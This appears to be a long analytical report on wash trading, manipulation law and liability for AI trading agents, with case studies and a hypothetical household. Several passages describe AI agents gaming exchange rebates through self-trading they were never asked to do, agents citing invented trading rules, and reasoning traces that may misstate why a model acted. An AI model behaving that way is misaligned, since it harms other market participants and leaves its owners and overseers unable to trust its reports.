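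Aloosh and Li (2024), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, checked statistical tests for wash trading against internal records that hackers had leaked from Mt. Gox, a major bitcoin exchange. The records showed which trades had the same customer on both sides. The tests based on first digits and round sizes were useful, but the one based on very large trades led to the wrong conclusion. Sirolly and colleagues report that self-matches made up only 1.4% of Mt. Gox's bitcoin volume. A test that works there may misjudge the amount of wash trading on an exchange where wash trading is much more common.

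The estimate also assumes that honest customers on every exchange choose round sizes about equally often. Trading agents could make this assumption false. An agent told to spend $50 on ether will buy an amount of ether that isn't round, and many such agents would look like wash traders if the benchmark were based on human trades. Kalshi's repeated $5,500 trades would look suspicious for the same reason if measured in ether.

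### One customer, several brokers

Gu split his trades between two brokers, so neither could see both sides. In the United States, regulators can now link such accounts using the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in stocks and listed options. The SEC decided to build it after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US stocks briefly lost nearly $1 trillion. The agency took months to work out what had happened, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

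The trail gives each customer the same number at every broker. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) describes how it does this without storing anyone's social security number. The broker converts the social security number into a code and sends the code to a separate part of the system, which converts it again. The broker never learns the result. Regulators can search for all of a customer's orders, whichever broker handled them. For a trader in Gu's position, the same customer number would appear on both sides of each trade.

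Trading through friends' accounts is harder to spot, because each friend has a different customer number. The audit trail defines a customer to include anyone whose instructions the broker is authorised to accept, so a friend's account would lead to the real trader if the broker knew about the arrangement. An AI agent has no social security number, so its orders presumably appear under its owner's customer number.

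In January 2026 the SEC approved the removal of all names, addresses and birth years from the trail because hackers might steal them. Regulators who want to know who is behind a customer number now have to ask the broker. This adds a step to an investigation, but regulators can still link accounts. Some brokers have asked whether the customer database is still necessary. The New York Stock Exchange replied that exchanges need the customer numbers to do their own policing.

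The audit trail does not cover futures, crypto or event contracts. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, notes that the older market-wide audit trails for stocks and options have closed, so regulators have no substitute. The trail is also a historical record and does not alert regulators in real time, as the law firm Katten points out in its summary of proposals to cut costs by storing some data for less time and dropping a search tool.

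Those costs have grown well beyond the original estimate, according to the SEC's *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), which opened a review in April. In August, SEC chair Paul Atkins said the agency would restructure the trail and rescind the 2012 rule that created it (Roland, *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, 2026). The SEC has since proposed to keep the trail and run it directly, with brokers and exchanges still sending their data to one place, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

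### Unrelated people with similar agents

Agents could also produce matching orders even when their owners have no connection. Koltsova (June 2026) wrote in *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* that risk staff at retail brokers were seeing "same timing, same size, same reaction to price" across unrelated accounts. Koltsova attributed many of these patterns to AI agents and argued that brokers should be suspicious of accounts that are too consistent.

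This anecdote is weak evidence. Koltsova works in marketing, the article's illustrations come from a company that sells risk software to brokers, and the article names no broker and gives no number of accounts. Customers who had bought the same conventional trading program would produce the same pattern.

Two people who give the same model similar instructions and the same market data will often get the same order, so their agents could plausibly trade alike without coordinating. DXRG's agents, for example, favoured assets on a list of the day's top gainers. If agents also run on a schedule, such as once a minute, their orders will arrive together.

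Surveillance staff can distinguish similar agents from wash traders by checking whether the accounts are buying or selling. Similar agents tend to buy at the same time and sell at the same time, so they rarely trade with each other, whereas wash traders have to take opposite sides. Similar agents are harder to distinguish from people who have agreed to push a price in one direction, because both groups place their orders on the same side.

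A broker could compare the suspicious accounts with others that use the same model. If all of them behave alike, the model is a more likely explanation than an agreement between the owners. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers keep agents' trading apart from the customer's own, so they know which orders to compare, at least for customers who use the official connection. The exchange may see only the broker's name. Proof of an agreement would have to come from messages between the owners or from the instructions they gave their agents, and the audit trail contains neither.

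### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Take a broker with 150,000 agent accounts, about as many as Robinhood had in September, and suppose that one account in 1,000 is wash trading to collect rewards. The detector catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
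|---|---|---|
| Wash trading | 150 | 135 |
| Honest | 149,850 | about 1,499 |
| **Total** | **150,000** | **about 1,634** |

Only 8% of the alerts are correct. If each alert takes an hour to review, one person would need about 41 working weeks to find the 135 offenders.

In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that break the rules, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *a* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct alerts is

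*ps / (ps + (1 − p)a)*

The result depends heavily on *p*. The same detector's alerts would be correct 94% of the time if 14% of accounts were offenders, which is the share of wallets that the Columbia method flagged on Polymarket. Surveillance therefore works much better on a venue where a badly designed reward has attracted many wash traders than at a broker where almost everyone is honest.

A second test helps if it uses different information, such as whether the accounts on the two sides share a bank account. Suppose it confirms 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms. That leaves 108 real cases and 30 false ones, so 78% of the remaining alerts are correct. A second test based on timing or order size would help much less, because an honest agent that trades in regular patterns could fail both tests. Many false alarms among agents may also arrive together, since an update to a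 popular model could change the behaviour of thousands of accounts on the same day.

### What the CFTC is building

The CFTC has turned to AI partly because it is short of staff. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told a House committee in April 2026 that the agency had lost more than a fifth of its workforce, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Chair Requests Budget Increase, Defends Enforcement Record*. He asked for $410 million for fiscal year 2027, a 12% increase. FedScoop reported that this budget provides for 650 full-time positions, which Selig considered adequate. It also reported that he described AI and automation as part of the surveillance systems the agency was building. Some of the tools are AI agents, according to PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026).

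Selig has since said that CFTC staff are developing their own tools to review data on swaps (privately negotiated derivatives) and support market surveillance, according to Traders Union, which cites an interview with CoinDesk. He said the tools already help the agency draw conclusions about certain trades. In October he still described the work as under way, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*.

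The CFTC held a public forum on AI in derivatives markets on 28 October. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) listed oversight of trades by autonomous agents among the subjects. According to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*, the CFTC's Selig promised a "grounded" approach that considers the risks and asked the industry for suggestions.

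The CFTC has apparently not published what patterns its tools look for or how often they raise false alarms. The agency has around 650 employees for all of its work and could not review many alerts like those in the broker example, so a low false-alarm rate may matter more to it than catching every offender.

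## When following the rules is still market manipulation

A trader can obey every rule of a trading venue and still break US or EU law against market manipulation. US courts have disagreed about when that happens. Surveillance can show that two accounts traded with each other, but most US rules against manipulation also require some proof of intent, while EU rules depend more on the effect of the trades.

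### The legal tests

The United States has separate rules for securities such as stocks and stock options (SEC), for derivatives such as futures and event contracts (CFTC), and for wholesale electricity (FERC). The EU covers most financial instruments in one law, the Market Abuse Regulation.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind | Must it affect the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash sales, Commodity Exchange Act | Buying and selling the same contract at the same or a similar price | Intent to avoid a genuine market position | No |
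| Wash sales, Securities Exchange Act | A trade that leaves the same person as the real owner | Purpose of creating a misleading appearance of active trading | No |
| Fraud: SEC Rule 10b-5, CFTC Rule 180.1, FERC Rule 1c.2 | A deceptive scheme, statement or practice connected with a trade | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Price manipulation, Commodity Exchange Act | Causing an artificial price | Specific intent to cause it | Yes |
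| Article 12, EU Market Abuse Regulation | Trades or orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or hold the price at an artificial level | None for the basic ban | No, a likely misleading signal is enough |

Someone who trades with themselves only to collect a rebate falls more easily under the US ban on wash sales in the Commodity Exchange Act than under the one in the Securities Exchange Act. The Commodity Exchange Act requires only that the trader arranged to end up with no real position, while the Securities Exchange Act also requires that the trader wanted to mislead others about how busy the market was.

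Accidental self-trades meet neither definition. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, generally considers them genuine trades, but it requires firms to have procedures to prevent a single algorithm from producing a pattern of them.

The CFTC and FERC modelled their fraud rules on the SEC's. Under these rules, conduct is reckless only if it departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person did not know what they were doing.

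Price manipulation is the hardest charge to prove because the CFTC has to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader both caused the artificial price and specifically intended it. Courts define an artificial price as one that does not reflect the basic forces of supply and demand, which is difficult to apply when the accused was the only bidder.

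Under Article 12, a trader whose orders sent a misleading signal can escape liability only by showing that they had a legitimate reason and that the orders followed a practice the regulator has formally accepted. The article separately bans deception and manipulating the calculation of a benchmark. EU criminal penalties, which come from a different law, do require intent.

### Whether an open trade can deceive

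Powhatan's argument that using a loophole is not fraud has serious defenders. Every trade on an exchange is real in the sense that money changes hands at a price both sides accepted. Buyers do not normally have to explain their reasons, which can include hedging, copying an index or lowering their taxes. If the payment formula is bad, its author can change it for everyone at once, whereas a prosecution punishes one trader for breaking an unwritten rule.

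The legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross made a broader version of this case in 1991, arguing that manipulation has no objective definition when the trades are real, and that it mostly deters itself. A trader who pushes a price up by buying will push it down again by selling, and will usually lose money. But this deterrent disappears if the trader has something else to gain from the higher price, like the wheat trader whose contracts settled at the closing price.

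The opposing view is that a trader can mislead others even if every recorded detail of a trade is correct. People treat prices and volumes as evidence of what traders want, and venues and counterparties make payments on that basis. Someone who buys only to trigger a payment gives them a false impression. FERC took this position against Powhatan.

The view that a hidden motive can make a trade deceptive needs a limit, because otherwise ordinary hedging would be illegal. The usual test is whether the trader had a reason to make the trade apart from the payment it triggered, which is close to the definition of an uneconomic trade. This test works well when the trader had only one motive, but most disputes involve traders who had, or say they had, two.

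### DRW's bids

In 2010 DRW, a trading firm founded by Don Wilson, took a position of more than $300 million in a little-traded interest-rate futures contract. The contract moved cash between the two sides every day, based on a settlement price. DRW's side received cash when rates rose and paid when they fell, so it could invest its receipts at high rates and borrow to cover its payments at low ones. If it received $1 million when rates were 4% and paid out $1 million when they were 2%, it would gain $20,000 a year in interest. DRW had bought the futures at almost the same rate as ordinary swaps, which lacked this advantage because they had no daily payments.

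According to Liman, Hou and colleagues (2018) in *District Court Rules That Where Bids Have an Underlying Legitimate Economic Rationale*, the clearing house set the daily settlement price mainly from the bids and offers in the last 15 minutes of trading, even if nobody traded. DRW then entered 2,895 bids from January to August 2011, 61% of them in those 15 minutes. None led to a completed trade, but 1,024 went into the settlement price and increased the payments to DRW.

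The CFTC sued for manipulation and attempted manipulation. Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in November 2018, after a trial without a jury. He accepted that DRW could move the settlement price and intended to, but found no evidence that the price was artificial. DRW thought the contract was worth more than it was bidding, so it would have welcomed a trade at that price. The broker MF Global once accepted a bid, at a rate well above that of ordinary swaps. The clearing house could not process the trade that day, MF Global backed out, and it later paid DRW $850,000 to settle.

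The CFTC had offered no credible evidence of what the contract was really worth, that DRW broke an exchange rule, or that it scared other traders away. It argued instead that any price DRW meant to influence was artificial by definition. Sullivan called this tautological, because it would stop anyone who already held a position from bidding for more, and he added that being smarter than one's counterparties is not illegal.

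The ruling therefore supports traders who exploit a formula with bids they would be glad to see accepted, but not those whose bids make sense only because of the formula. DRW was also unusually open, sending the clearing house a paper that explained its valuation. The clearing house refused a counterparty's request to ignore the bids.

Skadden (2018), a law firm, pointed out that the decision contradicted several CFTC settlements with banks, in which the agency had treated intent to affect a settlement price as enough for attempted manipulation, even if the bank was also hedging. Because the banks had settled, no court had tested that theory. The CFTC did not appeal, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Decides Not to Appeal DRW Ruling*. Jim Hamilton's blog (2018) reported that the CFTC's chairman at the time, Christopher Giancarlo, noted that the case involved the agency's powers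 before the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law.

Lewis Liman and his co-authors, lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, warned that the CFTC might turn to powers it gained under that act, including Rule 180.1 and a ban on intentionally or recklessly disrupting trading just before the close. Liman later became a federal judge and presided over a trial that showed how much difference the newer law makes.

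### A real purchase that was fraud

In October 2017 Neil Phillips, who ran a British hedge fund, paid about $2 million for an option on the South African rand. The option would pay $20 million if a dollar fell below 12.50 rand at any time before 2 January. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Phillips* (2025), the rate fell to 12.52 on 18 December and then rose again.

In the early hours of 26 December, with American and European markets closed, Phillips told a banker in Singapore to sell dollars for rand and said his aim was to "trade thru" 12.50. The banker sold $25 million, then $50 million, then $200 million, then more in batches of $100 million. After he had sold $725 million in less than an hour, the rate touched 12.499. Phillips told him to stop and asked for proof of the price.

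All these purchases were genuine, and one of the sellers was Morgan Stanley, whose group owed the $20 million. The rate soon returned to 12.545. If Phillips's fund had bought its rand at an average of 12.53 per dollar, selling it all at that point would have cost the fund about $900,000, far less than the $20 million payout. The fund instead waited two days and sold most of the rand after the currency had strengthened.

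A jury convicted Phillips of commodities fraud on the theory that he traded to deceive the option's counterparty into paying. The judge sentenced him to time served and a $1 million fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2025. It found no error in the trial judge's decision not to require proof of an artificial price and held that Phillips had fair notice that his conduct was unlawful. Phillips (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in April.

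DRW and Phillips both moved a number to increase a payout, and neither lied about a price. The legal claims were different, since fraud does not require an artificial price. The evidence of motive was also very different. DRW had a valuation model that explained its bids. Phillips's expert witness suggested that Phillips might have had a legitimate reason to buy rand, which was to keep his exposure to the currency after the option paid out. But the jury had his calls and chats, in which he said he was trying to trigger the option. Without them, the prosecution would have had to rely on the trading pattern, mainly the odd hour, his indifference to price and the sudden stop at 12.499.

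### Mango Markets

Avraham Eisenberg's case is often cited as a victory for "code is law", the idea that anything a blockchain program allows is permitted. In October 2022 Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a crypto platform where customers could trade perpetual futures and borrow against their positions. He used two accounts to sell himself a large number of perpetual futures on MNGO, the platform's token. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges whose prices Mango Markets used, and the token's price rose more than tenfold.

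In round numbers, the trader's account A buys 100 million contracts from the trader's account B at 4 cents, and the price rises to 50 cents. A now shows a gain of $46 million, which the platform accepts as security for a loan. B owes $46 million but has only its deposit. The trader withdraws A's loan in other people's crypto and abandons both accounts. When MNGO falls back, the security is worth little, and the platform's other customers bear the loss.

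In 2024 a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three verdicts, but for different reasons. He vacated the two commodities convictions because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and the case, he found, had too little connection with the New York district where it was tried. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could therefore prosecute those charges again.

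Only the wire fraud acquittal concerned whether Eisenberg had deceived anyone. The judge found that Mango Markets had no terms of service and did not require borrowers to promise repayment. The platform itself calculated the value of the collateral, so Eisenberg had made no false statement about it.

WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge did not treat Mango Markets' code as relevant to whether the purchases on other exchanges were lawful. This limits the ruling, because even if Mango permitted Eisenberg to borrow, it could not permit him to distort MNGO's price elsewhere.

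Prosecutors have appealed the acquittal, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies repayment and that the platform's user guide described interest and repayment. They also compared the code to a bank's loan-approval software, arguing that a customer who deceives the software has still deceived the bank. The comparison is strong if the customer enters a false income, but Eisenberg entered nothing false. He changed the price that the software looked up, so prosecutors still need something like the theory in Phillips, that trades can themselves be the deception. The appeals court has apparently not ruled yet.

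### Whose intention counts

Prosecutors can prove intent even when software chose the individual orders, if a person had the software designed to manipulate the market. In *United States v. Michael Coscia*, a federal appeals court upheld a trader's convictions for spoofing and fraud (Judge Ripple, 2017). Prosecutors alleged that Coscia had commissioned a program to place small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, so that the large orders would create an illusion of supply or demand.

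A Singapore case examined more closely whose state of mind matters when software trades. In 2017 a fault on the crypto exchange Quoine emptied much of its order book, and the trading firm B2C2's software sold ether there at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked in 2020 at what the software's programmer knew from the time he wrote the code until the trades took place, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. This was a contract dispute, but a court could reason similarly about a fixed-rule trading algorithm in a manipulation case.

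A customer's AI agent fits neither case well, because nobody wrote its trading method. The company that trained the language model probably knew nothing about the exchange, and the owner may have typed only "maximise the value of my account". If the agent finds that self-trading is profitable, the plan exists only in the model's output. US law does not treat the model as a person with a guilty mind, so a court would have to find the required intent in a human or a company.

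An owner who asked for the scheme is in Coscia's position, and so, probably, is one who noticed it and approved it. Deliberately avoiding the truth does not help either, because US courts often treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The difficult case is an owner who simply never looked. Under a test based on intent, that owner is better off than one who reads the agent's trades every evening, which gives owners a reason not to read them.

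### Prompts, logs and reasoning traces

In the JPMorgan and Powhatan cases, much of the evidence of purpose came from emails. An agent's owner may never discuss the strategy with another person, but the instructions to the agent can also be evidence of purpose. "Trade between my two accounts until we reach the reward tier" is about as clear as Phillips's chat with his banker. "Reach the reward tier at the lowest cost" is ambiguous, because the agent could also reach the tier through honest trading.

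Logs can establish what the owner knew and when. If the agent reported "sold 100 contracts to our own order, rebate received" and the owner replied "good, do more", the later trades are much easier to call intentional than the first ones. If the owner never opened the log, it shows only that the information was available.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a decision before acting, are weaker evidence of why it acted than they seem. If a trace describes a plan for the model to trade with itself for the rebate, it shows that the model produced the plan, but the stated reasons may not be what caused the trade. Before DXRG reworded its prompts, for example, its agents often cited trading rules that nobody had given them. A trace that gives respectable reasons might be equally unreliable, and a company could also train a model to write such reasons.

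Investigators can rerun a software agent's decision, which they can't do with Phillips. If they have the same version of the model, its instructions and the market data it received, they could replay the session many times with and without the rebate. If most of the self-trades disappeared without the rebate, then the rebate caused them, whatever reason was recorded in the trace. This test shows whether the trades had any other reason more directly than most evidence about human traders does. It does not prove what the owner intended, and it is possible only if someone kept the records and the old model.

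### One agent under each test

Suppose an owner connects an agent to one account and tells it only to maximise the account's value. The exchange does not block self-matches, charges takers 1 cent per contract and pays makers 1.2 cents. The agent reads the fee schedule and starts selling 100 contracts to itself and buying them back at the market price. It does this 1,000 times a day. Each round trip earns 40 cents, so the owner makes $400 a day. The agent adds 200,000 contracts a day to a market where everyone else trades 50,000, so it produces 80% of the volume.

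The likely results, if each rule covered this market, depend on what the owner knew:

| Rule | The owner never looked | The owner saw the self-trades and let them continue |
|---|---|---|
| US wash sales, derivatives | Probably no violation, because no person meant to avoid a real position | Probably a violation |
| US wash sales, securities | Probably no violation | Uncertain, because the owner wanted rebates and not a false appearance of activity |
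| US fraud rules | A violation only if failing to look was reckless | Probably a violation |
| US price manipulation | No violation, because the price did not move | No violation |
| EU Article 12 | Probably a violation | Probably a violation |

The securities result in the second column is less favourable to the owner than it may seem. A court ruled against Gu even though he was trading for rebates, and a judge could infer that someone who knowingly produces 80% of a market's volume also intends to create a false appearance. But Gu had misled his brokers, and an owner who answered every question truthfully would have a better defence.

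Under the fraud rules, the answer in the first column depends on how obvious the risk was. An owner who has never heard of maker rebates and uses a broker's standard settings has probably been careless at most. Recklessness is easier to argue if the owner gave the agent two accounts, switched off a self-trading check or ignored a warning from the exchange.

The size of the trading matters most under Article 12. Two self-trades in a busy market would hardly have misled anyone about demand, but self-trades making up 80% of volume almost certainly would. The owner also could not point to an accepted market practice of trading with oneself for rebates.

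### Judging by effect or by recklessness

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that self-learning trading programs can undermine laws that depend on intent and causation, because nobody may be able to explain why a program chose a strategy. Investigators examining Byrd's spoofing trader, for example, would have found only a table of estimated profits.

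One solution is to judge trades by their effects, as Article 12 largely does. The owner's ignorance would then be no excuse, and owners would have a reason to supervise their agents. But an effect test can also catch accidental trades, like the language models' self-matches in TradeGauntlet. In a quiet market, a few such trades could be a large share of the day's volume. An effect test also would not have made the DRW case easy, because a court would still have had to decide what the contract was worth before calling the price artificial.

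Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a different approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI agents lack human-like intentions, the law should hold the people and companies that use them to objective standards of conduct. For a trading agent, that could mean asking whether a reasonable owner would have blocked self-matches or noticed 1,000 of them a day. The recklessness standard already covers the worst cases, but a standard of reasonable care would also cover negligent owners.

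Lawmakers could also use different tests for different consequences. Taking back $400 a day in rebates that the venue never meant to pay does little injustice to an owner who knew nothing, but fining or imprisoning that owner would be unjust. Lawmakers could let venues recover the money whenever the trades had no purpose apart from the reward, and reserve penalties for people who intended the scheme or recklessly allowed it. The EU already makes a similar distinction by requiring intent for criminal penalties but not for its basic ban on market manipulation.

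## Who is responsible for an agent's trades

When an agent trades with itself and no person intended it, there may be nobody to convict, but money has still changed hands. Regulators and traders who lost money could try to hold five parties responsible: the account holder, the agent's builder, the company that trained its model, the broker and the trading venue. Each has some duties under existing rules, but most of those rules date from before households could delegate trading to software.

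### One household's month

Nora and Paul are married, and each has an account with a US broker that offers event contracts. Nora buys an agent from a small software company. The agent runs on a large AI company's model. She connects it to both accounts, tells it to grow the balances with as little risk as possible, and stops monitoring it.

The exchange divides $30,000 of rebates a month among makers in proportion to the contracts they trade, and it charges takers 0.2 cents per contract. The other makers trade 3 million contracts a month. The agent reads the program's rules and trades 6 million contracts back and forth between the two accounts. The exchange's self-match check lets these trades through because the accounts have different owners. The agent earns two-thirds of the pool, or $20,000, and pays $12,000 in fees.

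| | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Nora and Paul | +$8,000 |
| Exchange | +$12,000 |
| Other makers | −$20,000 |

The exchange pays out the same $30,000 as before, collects more in fees and can advertise three times the volume.

### The account holder

The trades bind Nora and Paul. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. Brokers' terms also make customers responsible for their agents' trades. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes customers as "ultimately responsible" for the trades an agent places, and its current disclosures state that customers "assume all risk" for an agent's orders and that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents.

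Such terms can settle who pays when the customer and the broker disagree, but they don't bind the SEC or the CFTC, and a private contract can't make someone guilty of an offence that requires intent. Lawyers from Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, read the terms as suggesting that the user answers for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the AI, which seems too broad for these reasons.

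It still makes sense to start with the account holder, because Nora chose the agent, gave it the money and could have switched it off, and the household would have kept the profit. If owners did not answer for their agents, anyone could run wash trades through software and blame the software.

If Nora had hired a person to trade for her, the US Commodity Exchange Act would treat that person's acts within the job as her own, whether or not she knew about them. But the statute refers to an agent "or other person", which implies that an agent must be a person, and software is not one. Even if a court read the wording to include software, the software would have no guilty intent to attribute to Nora. She therefore probably faces less legal risk with a software agent than with an employee who did the same thing, and that difference is hard to justify.

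Nora, however, may never have heard of a maker rebate. If the agent trades 100 contracts at a time, it makes 60,000 trades a month, or 2,000 a day, too many for her to review individually. She could still read a monthly statement. An owner whose accounts show $20,000 in rebates and almost no gain or loss on prices ought to be curious, so it is reasonable to expect owners to check the totals.

Futures exchanges can also discipline customers under their own rules, which sometimes set a lower standard than the law does. CME, the largest US futures exchange group, bans wash trades by anyone who "reasonably should know" that the orders are meant to avoid market risk. A similar rule on Nora's exchange could apply to an owner who ignored obvious signs of wash trading, although the exchange would have to decide what it means for an order placed by software to have a purpose.

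### The builder of the agent

The best-known attempt to punish the builder of a trading program failed. The British trader Navinder Sarao hired Jitesh Thakkar's Chicago company, Edge Financial Technologies, to write the program. One function kept Sarao's large orders at the back of the queue at their price by slightly changing an order's size each time another order arrived behind it. Other traders could see these orders, but the orders were unlikely to trade, which suits a spoofer.

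In 2018 US prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. Sarao, who had pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, testified for the prosecution. Thakkar argued that he had built what a customer ordered without knowing the customer would use it to break the law. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy before the jury deliberated, because the evidence did not show an agreement between the two men. The jury could not agree on the other counts, with 10 of the 12 jurors favouring acquittal. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2019.

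The CFTC had more success with a civil case, which Edge settled in 2020 by agreeing to pay $72,600, three times what Sarao had paid for the program. The outcome suggests that a builder can face civil consequences even when a criminal case fails, though a settlement does not establish much about builders in general.

The builder of Nora's agent was less involved in the offence than Thakkar was. The builder sold a general trading agent, did not write a function for self-trading and had never heard of this exchange's rebates. The CFTC could hold the builder liable for aiding a violation of derivatives law only by proving that it helped wilfully. In securities cases, the SEC can also pursue someone who recklessly gives substantial help. Both kinds of case require that someone else committed the violation, and perhaps nobody did here.

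Still, builders affect every customer when they write the agent's standing instructions, choose its tools and test it before release. DXRG, for example, nearly eliminated its agents' citations of invented rules, largely by rewording a prompt. If a thousand households used the same agent, its builder could add a check for trades between linked accounts in one update, while each owner would have to discover the problem separately. Thakkar's defence would also be much weaker for a company that had received complaints about self-trading and changed nothing, or that advertised its agent as a way to collect rebates.

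Some duties apply to builders inside the securities industry before anything goes wrong. People at FINRA member firms who are mainly responsible for designing a trading algorithm must register and pass an exam. An independent company that sells agents to households has no such duty, unless the law treats it as an adviser or broker. The lawyers on LexBlog point out that it is unclear whether an autonomous system that recommends trades gives "investment advice", and if it does, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. They expect the SEC to answer case by case, through enforcement actions that could take years to litigate.

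### The company that trained the model

AI companies have the fewest specific duties of the five. In a June letter to the SEC led by Foster and Sherman (2026), seven members of Congress complained that these companies had so far "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework".

Companies that train models have a lot of influence over how trading agents behave. Claude Sonnet's refusals in TradeGauntlet suggest that training can make a model turn down openly manipulative work. A company that trained its model to recognise pointless trades between related accounts could prevent them in every agent built on that model. Builders and brokers can't do this for the whole market.

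But a model company normally sees only the text that an agent sends it, which in Nora's case might not show that the two account owners are married. The contract may also limit what the company can do with the information it receives. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, in a version for employees who tested the broker's own agent before its launch, names Anthropic as the model's supplier. Anthropic may use customers' data only to provide the service to Robinhood. A regulator could hardly blame Anthropic for not investigating customers when it was not allowed to use their data for that purpose.

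In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan's column *A view from DC* recounts Ferguson's warning that punishing a developer because others might misuse a multipurpose tool would exceed the agency's authority and discourage innovation. The column also argues that consumer-protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do. The two positions are compatible if the liability falls on the business that uses the agent and not on whoever trained the model.

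Ordinary lawsuits would not help the other market makers much either. US courts generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a negligent stranger. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it covers harm such as injury and property damage, not trading losses.

### The broker

US brokers must supervise their own business, and the SEC's Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) adds specific controls for firms that connect directly to a stock or options exchange. These firms must block orders that exceed set credit limits or look like errors, and must have procedures for meeting regulatory requirements, including watching for manipulation after the trade. Each firm must keep these measures under its direct control, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

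A firm can break the rule without intending harm. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

The rule has gaps that matter for customers' agents. When a retail broker sends orders through a wholesaler, the rule applies mainly to the wholesaler, which connects to the exchange but usually doesn't know who the customer is. The rule also covers only securities. Event contracts on a regulated US exchange fall under the CFTC, which requires brokers to diligently supervise how their employees and agents handle accounts. A trading agent that Nora bought elsewhere acts for her, so the broker can argue that this duty doesn't cover it.

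In Europe, a standard called RTS 6 sets out more detailed duties for investment firms that use trading algorithms. They must test an algorithm before using it and limit the size and number of its orders. They must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for these duties. RTS 6 doesn't bind households, though, so a European version of Nora would have no duty to test her agent. A European broker that offered its own agent would find it much harder to escape the standard than one that only accepted orders from customers' agents.

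FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA listed agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority the user intended, or take so many steps that their work is hard to audit. FINRA also warned about poorly designed reward structures, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. An agent that learns to maximise rebates is an example, although in Nora's case the exchange designed the reward.

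The report does not create new legal obligations, and much of it concerns AI that firms use. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) takes it to mean that FINRA expects some human oversight or quality testing when firms rely on generative AI. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Both points are easier to apply to a broker's own agent than to a customer's.

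Robinhood's earlier assistant could prepare an order, but Robinhood promised that no trade would go through until the customer tapped a button to confirm it. Under the employee-testing agreement for the newer built-in agent, the agent can trade without confirmation once the user turns approvals off, and it can run scheduled tasks as often as every minute. Robinhood selects the model, provides the tools and keeps records of prompts, outputs and actions, partly for compliance monitoring. The user nevertheless takes full responsibility for any wash trading or other manipulation by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". Under these terms, Robinhood has a larger role in the trading than it had with the earlier assistant, but the customer is no less responsible. The public terms may differ.

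US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with it, so customers cannot sign away a broker's duty to supervise. Robinhood's statement that it does not supervise outside agents can be consistent with that duty, because a broker can monitor orders without knowing anything about the software behind them. Under the employee agreement, the company's existing surveillance stays in place.

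Brokers can also act on what they see, as Gu's first two did when they froze his accounts. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren after the meme-stock episode of 2021, Robinhood quoted a term that lets it restrict a customer's trading at any time without notice. A broker that carries both Nora's and Paul's accounts would see their shared address and thousands of trades between them. But it has some reason to delay acting, since many brokers earn more when customers trade more. Finder reports that about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts, with more than $1.6 billion in trading volume, or roughly $8,000 per customer.

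Brokers can fairly answer that they see only the accounts they carry. If Paul had used a different broker, neither firm would have seen both sides, as in Gu's case. A broker that had to judge the purpose of every order would also block many honest customers. Requiring brokers to investigate striking patterns in their customers' accounts is more reasonable than making them guarantee that every agent follows the rules.

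### The venue that wrote the program

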